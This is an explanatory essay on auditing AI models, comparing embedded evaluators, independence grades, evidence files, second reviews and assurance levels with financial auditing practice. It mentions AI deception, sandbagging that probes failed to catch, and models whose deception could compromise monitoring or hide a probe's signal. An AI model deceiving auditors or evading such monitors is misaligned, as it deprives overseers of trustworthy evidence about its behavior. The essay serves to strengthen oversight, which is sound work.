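The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different way to assign and pay auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Some auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and visited randomly assigned factories, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the fee. Pollution also has a true level that a second technician can measure,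 which makes a lenient auditor easier to catch.

Model auditors would find it hard to avoid depending on a few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If its clients were equally large, a firm would need at least ten to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. There are few leading AI developers, so a specialist firm would have to find other work or accept a looser limit. Many of the relevant experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members with shares take part if they disclose them.

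Auditor independence mainly protects against leniency that serves the auditor's own interests, such as accepting a reassuring score without opening the output behind it. It does little to prevent honest mistakes such as anchoring.

For interpretability evidence, independence should also cover the choice of test. If the developer picks the probe, the layer and the alarm threshold, an outside auditor may only be confirming that the test produces the result the developer reported. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria for success. An auditor who has to use the developer's tool could still choose which transcripts to run it on and test it on models with planted behaviors that the developer hasn't seen.

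### Auditors inside AI companies

Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October 2026 and supplied their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The terms also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo calls essential.

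*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledged in September. OpenAI says the program fulfills a different promise it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Working inside a company lets auditors examine models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have often received only the final version, shortly before release, although some of the most severe risks may arise before then, while the company is using the model internally. Auditors with earlier access could also check whether an interpretability result from an early snapshot still holds for the released model.

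Model auditors will usually depend on the audited company's computers, because a tool that reads a model's activations needs access to the model. They will often depend on the company's software too. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, so it is better placed than most auditors to build its own tools.

Auditors who share an office with developers may also come to see things the developers' way. Accountants call this a familiarity threat, and they limit it by regularly replacing the partner who leads an audit. A model audit team could rotate the people who interpret the tool's output, even if the technical staff who run the tool stay.

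The rules on publication have already affected what readers can learn from an assessment. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it, so readers can judge how far those findings rest on evidence they cannot see.

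Readers of a financial audit don't see most of the evidence either, but a regulator can open the auditor's files and check whether the evidence supports the opinion. Without such an inspector, the public has to rely on METR's judgment and honesty about whatever Anthropic redacts.

### Grading independence instead of declaring it

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents, including audits in which another AI agent does some of the work. The protocol grades independence from 0 to 3 in three respects, whereas accountants usually treat it as a yes-or-no question.

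| What the grade covers | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal ($P$): who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review themselves | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor |
| Substrate ($S$): what technology the two sides share | Same model, software and hosting | No shared AI components, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat |
| Evidence ($E$): who could have altered the records | The agent's own account | Protected hardware vouches for the records as they are made |

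The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

$$g = \min(P, S, E).$$

Suppose a developer pays an outside firm to audit its model. The firm uses an AI investigator and a natural-language autoencoder, both built from the audited model and running on the developer's system, and reads logs the developer controls. On a plain reading of the scale, the firm scores 2 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so the audit's grade is 0. A traditional declaration of independence would cover only the principal.

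Shared technology matters because two similar systems may miss the same problems. If each misses a share $p$ of problems and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each system misses 10% of problems ($p = 0.10$) and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of problems get past both. With a correlation of 0.44, about 5% do, so the second system catches only about half of what the first missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive that correlation from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. Those judges were rating text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

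The researchers then calculated how often different arrangements would catch and report a fault, using the fault type that each handled worst. An outside firm that used the same model family as the audited agent scored 8.9%. An internal team that used different technology and well-protected records scored 51.6%. These percentages follow from values that the researchers chose, so they illustrate the argument and don't measure real audits. The researchers also acknowledge a flaw in the scale, which is that an audit can fail their suggested minimum for high-risk systems and still outscore one that meets it. The minimum is a 2 in every respect. The internal team falls short of it, but an audit that just meets it scores only 45.8%.

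Interpretability tools don't fit neatly on the substrate scale. An autoencoder made from copies of the audited model may read its activations better because the two are so similar. A tool from an unrelated model might avoid shared blind spots but read the activations badly. An auditor can gain some independence by changing the prompt and rerunning the model, which doesn't rely on the autoencoder's descriptions.

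Authentic records can also mislead if they cover too little. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification software that had to exclude 82 web addresses from its records because it might have read only part of the content. A digital signature on such a record would be valid even if the record described only the beginning of a file. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out. For an autoencoder result, that would mean listing the model snapshot, the transcripts and the tokens. A reader could then see that "no sign of deception" refers to 50 tokens from each transcript.

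### What counts as evidence, and what goes in the file

Financial auditors need enough relevant and reliable evidence. They generally trust a bank's letter more than a client's own record of its bank balance. ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing audit quality, lists automation bias among the unconscious biases that can interfere with skepticism. Knowing about a bias often isn't enough to prevent it, so the evidence requirements probably matter more than the warning.

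In 2024, the PCAOB amended the US standards on audits that use technology to analyze electronic data. An auditor who uses one analysis for more than one purpose has to meet the objective of each. Model auditors could use a similar rule. If an autoencoder's output first suggests that a model is hiding something, the same output shouldn't also count as confirmation. To confirm the suspicion, the auditor would need new transcripts, a different method or an experiment on the model.

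Documentation protects against selective reporting and lost caveats. Under the international standard, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did and concluded. *AI in audit* (2025), guidance from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), applies the UK version of this standard to AI tools. Auditors must document the tools in the audit file, but the firm can keep some information about a tool's development centrally. The FRC issued further guidance in 2026 on generative AI and AI agents. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* explains that firms and the individuals responsible for audits remain accountable for the quality of the work.

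A file on an interpretability finding should contain enough for another auditor to repeat the test:

- the versions of the model and the tool;
- the layers and tokens the team examined, and how it chose them;
- every question it put to an activation oracle, including those that produced nothing useful;
- the alarm threshold, and when the team set it;
- the tool's error rates on test models, and how their makers trained them;
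- the full output, with the passages that the report quotes marked.

The last item would let a reviewer see whether the word "deception" appeared in 40 descriptions or in the one that reached the report.

Good rules don't ensure well-documented audits, even among accountants, who have had far longer than model auditors to learn to document their work. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that professional bodies inspecting smaller UK audits still find gaps in supporting evidence and incomplete records of how auditors reached their conclusions.

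### A second partner, then an inspector

Before the auditor of a listed company signs the opinion, a second partner from outside the audit team reviews the team's most important judgments. This guards against anchoring and confirmation bias, since the team may have held one view of the client for months.

The FRC reports that UK audit firms that investigated the causes of their own failures found that senior staff often became involved too late or were too close to the detail to step back. Inspectors also found weaknesses in second-partner reviews at some smaller firms. These findings come from audits that had gone wrong, so they don't show how often reviews succeed.

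In a model audit, the second reviewer should see some transcripts and raw tool output before reading the team's conclusion, and should have the authority to hold back the report. The reviewer also needs to understand the tool, or a fluent description of the model's internal state could persuade the reviewer and the team for the same reason.

Outside inspectors then check the audit firms. The FRC inspected 116 audits in its latest annual cycle, and 79% needed no more than limited improvements. At the six largest firms, the share rose from 74% in 2021/22 to 83% in 2025/26. Inspection may have contributed, but firms changed their quality systems over the same period, and the FRC's sample varies from year to year. Results differ widely between firms. At BDO, one of the six, half of the inspected audits met that standard in each of the last two years.

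Inspectors can also find problems with how an entire profession uses its tools. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the FRC, the UK audit regulator, used information from 2024 to examine how the six largest UK firms approve automated tools for use in audits. All six tested whether the tools worked as intended and gave reliable output, but none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms mostly tracked how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing purposes. Only two recorded a tool's limitations on their approval forms, although others said they covered limitations in training and guidance.

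An accurate chart can still lead auditors to follow up less, so testing whether a tool works does not show whether auditors work better with it. The 2025 findings mean that these firms had no systematic way to notice such an effect in their own audits, even though they had routinely used some of the tools for years. The FRC encouraged them to develop one. In 2026, it announced a further review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI.

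Brundage and colleagues propose a similar inspector for AI audits, who could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The inspector could use test models to measure what the FRC found accounting firms were not measuring. It could run a trial like the one proposed earlier for human auditors by sending the same models to several audit firms. Results could be combined over several years to make up for the shortage of experts.

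An inspector could also read what the developer has redacted. That would keep commercial secrets private while giving the public some assurance that the evidence supports the auditor's conclusion.

### How sure is the auditor?

Accountants have standard ways to express doubt. They also distinguish limited assurance, which comes from a lighter review, from reasonable assurance, which comes from a full audit. The table shows how the four kinds of audit opinion could apply to an interpretability test for one specific behavior. The last column is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested.

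| Opinion | What it means in accounting | Counterpart for an interpretability test |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The accounts are fair in all important respects | The tool caught planted versions of the behavior at a stated rate, and found none here |
| Qualified | They are fair except for a specific problem | The same, except for a stated gap, such as the use of an early snapshot |
| Adverse | They are seriously and pervasively wrong | The tool indicated the behavior, and an experiment on the model confirmed it |
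| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide | The tool missed the planted versions, or the developer refused the necessary access |

The disclaimer may be the most useful of the four. It gives auditors a respectable way to report that a tool found nothing and that this means very little. Without that option, they may feel pressure to present a weak result as a clean one. When a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion.

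Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI assurance levels for the audit as a whole. Each level adds access and time, and rules out more ways in which the conclusion could be wrong:

| Level | Typical access and duration | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Mostly black-box, for weeks or a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
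| 2, moderate | Some access to internals, documents and staff, for months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

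In January 2026, they described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for developers of advanced AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

Assurance levels measure how confident the auditor is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Reporting this confidence separately from the company's safety should reduce false assurance, because readers can see when a favorable report rests on, for example, three weeks of black-box testing.

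Higher assurance levels include more interpretability work, with "comprehensive interpretability research" at level 3. But access and effort don't guarantee that a tool detects anything. The team in the sandbagging game could run probes inside the models but still misjudged four of five. If white-box access raises the stated level of assurance while the tools add little to what auditors learn from the transcript, the level could make readers overconfident. An audit report could avoid this by stating how much the tools improved auditors' judgments on test models alongside the level of access.

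### What the public thinks an audit guarantees

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what people think an audit guarantees and what it actually guarantees. A clean opinion means only that the auditor has reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no serious misstatement, but many people take it to mean that the company is healthy and honest. A company with accurate accounts can still fail, and a careful auditor can miss a well-hidden fraud.

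The gap could easily be wider for AI. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 1 conclusion, three weeks of testing produced "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A headline based on this might read "Auditors find AI safe from misuse". But the conclusion covers one type of misuse and one system, and testing at that level can miss abilities that take skill to bring out.

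Interpretability makes the problem worse if people think auditors have read the model's mind. A politician who hears that auditors "looked inside the model and found no deception" will probably assume a much more thorough test than a probe with a known error rate. A standard sentence in each report could help, such as "This tool detected 4 in 10 of the planted problems we tried it on." It would be harder to misread than a general warning about limitations, and journalists could quote it.

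Audit conclusions about AI also go out of date faster than those about company accounts. A company's accounts for last year don't change after the audit, except to correct errors, but a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to list the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions change. An interpretability result should normally lapse when the developer trains the model further, unless someone repeats the test.

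### When no standard defines a sound model

A financial auditor who finds a warehouse full of unsold coats can look up how to value them. If the coats will sell for less than they cost, accounting rules require the company to write down their value. The auditor and the client agree on this rule, even if they disagree about the likely selling price.

Model auditors have no such rule for cases where a natural-language autoencoder's explanations mention deception in 3% of transcripts. Nobody has established how many mentions make a model unsound, whether they matter if the model behaved acceptably, or what size of error is too small to report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for advanced AI systems.

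This is a good reason to be wary of the comparison with accounting. The words "audit" and "assurance" suggest that someone has compared the model with an accepted standard. But a team could be independent, document everything, pass its second review and satisfy an inspector without anyone knowing whether its test had much to do with safety. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high independence grade on a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

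Auditors can use the company's own criteria instead, but then the company decides what counts as a problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An independent reviewer can therefore usefully challenge how a company applies its own threshold. It is harder to judge whether the threshold is in the right place, and accounting has no method for doing so.

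Writing a detailed standard now could also backfire. If it required a low score on a particular deception probe, developers would have a reason to train models until the score fell, which might hide the signal without removing the behavior. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn against locking in immature practices.

The analogy with financial auditing works better for specific claims. An auditor can check whether a developer ran a probe on the released version, reported all the results, and measured the false alarm rate as it said, all without a definition of a sound model. Most accounting safeguards can help with claims like these. Until there is a standard for judging a model's overall safety, auditors could give formal opinions on the specific claims and present their view of overall safety separately, as expert judgment.
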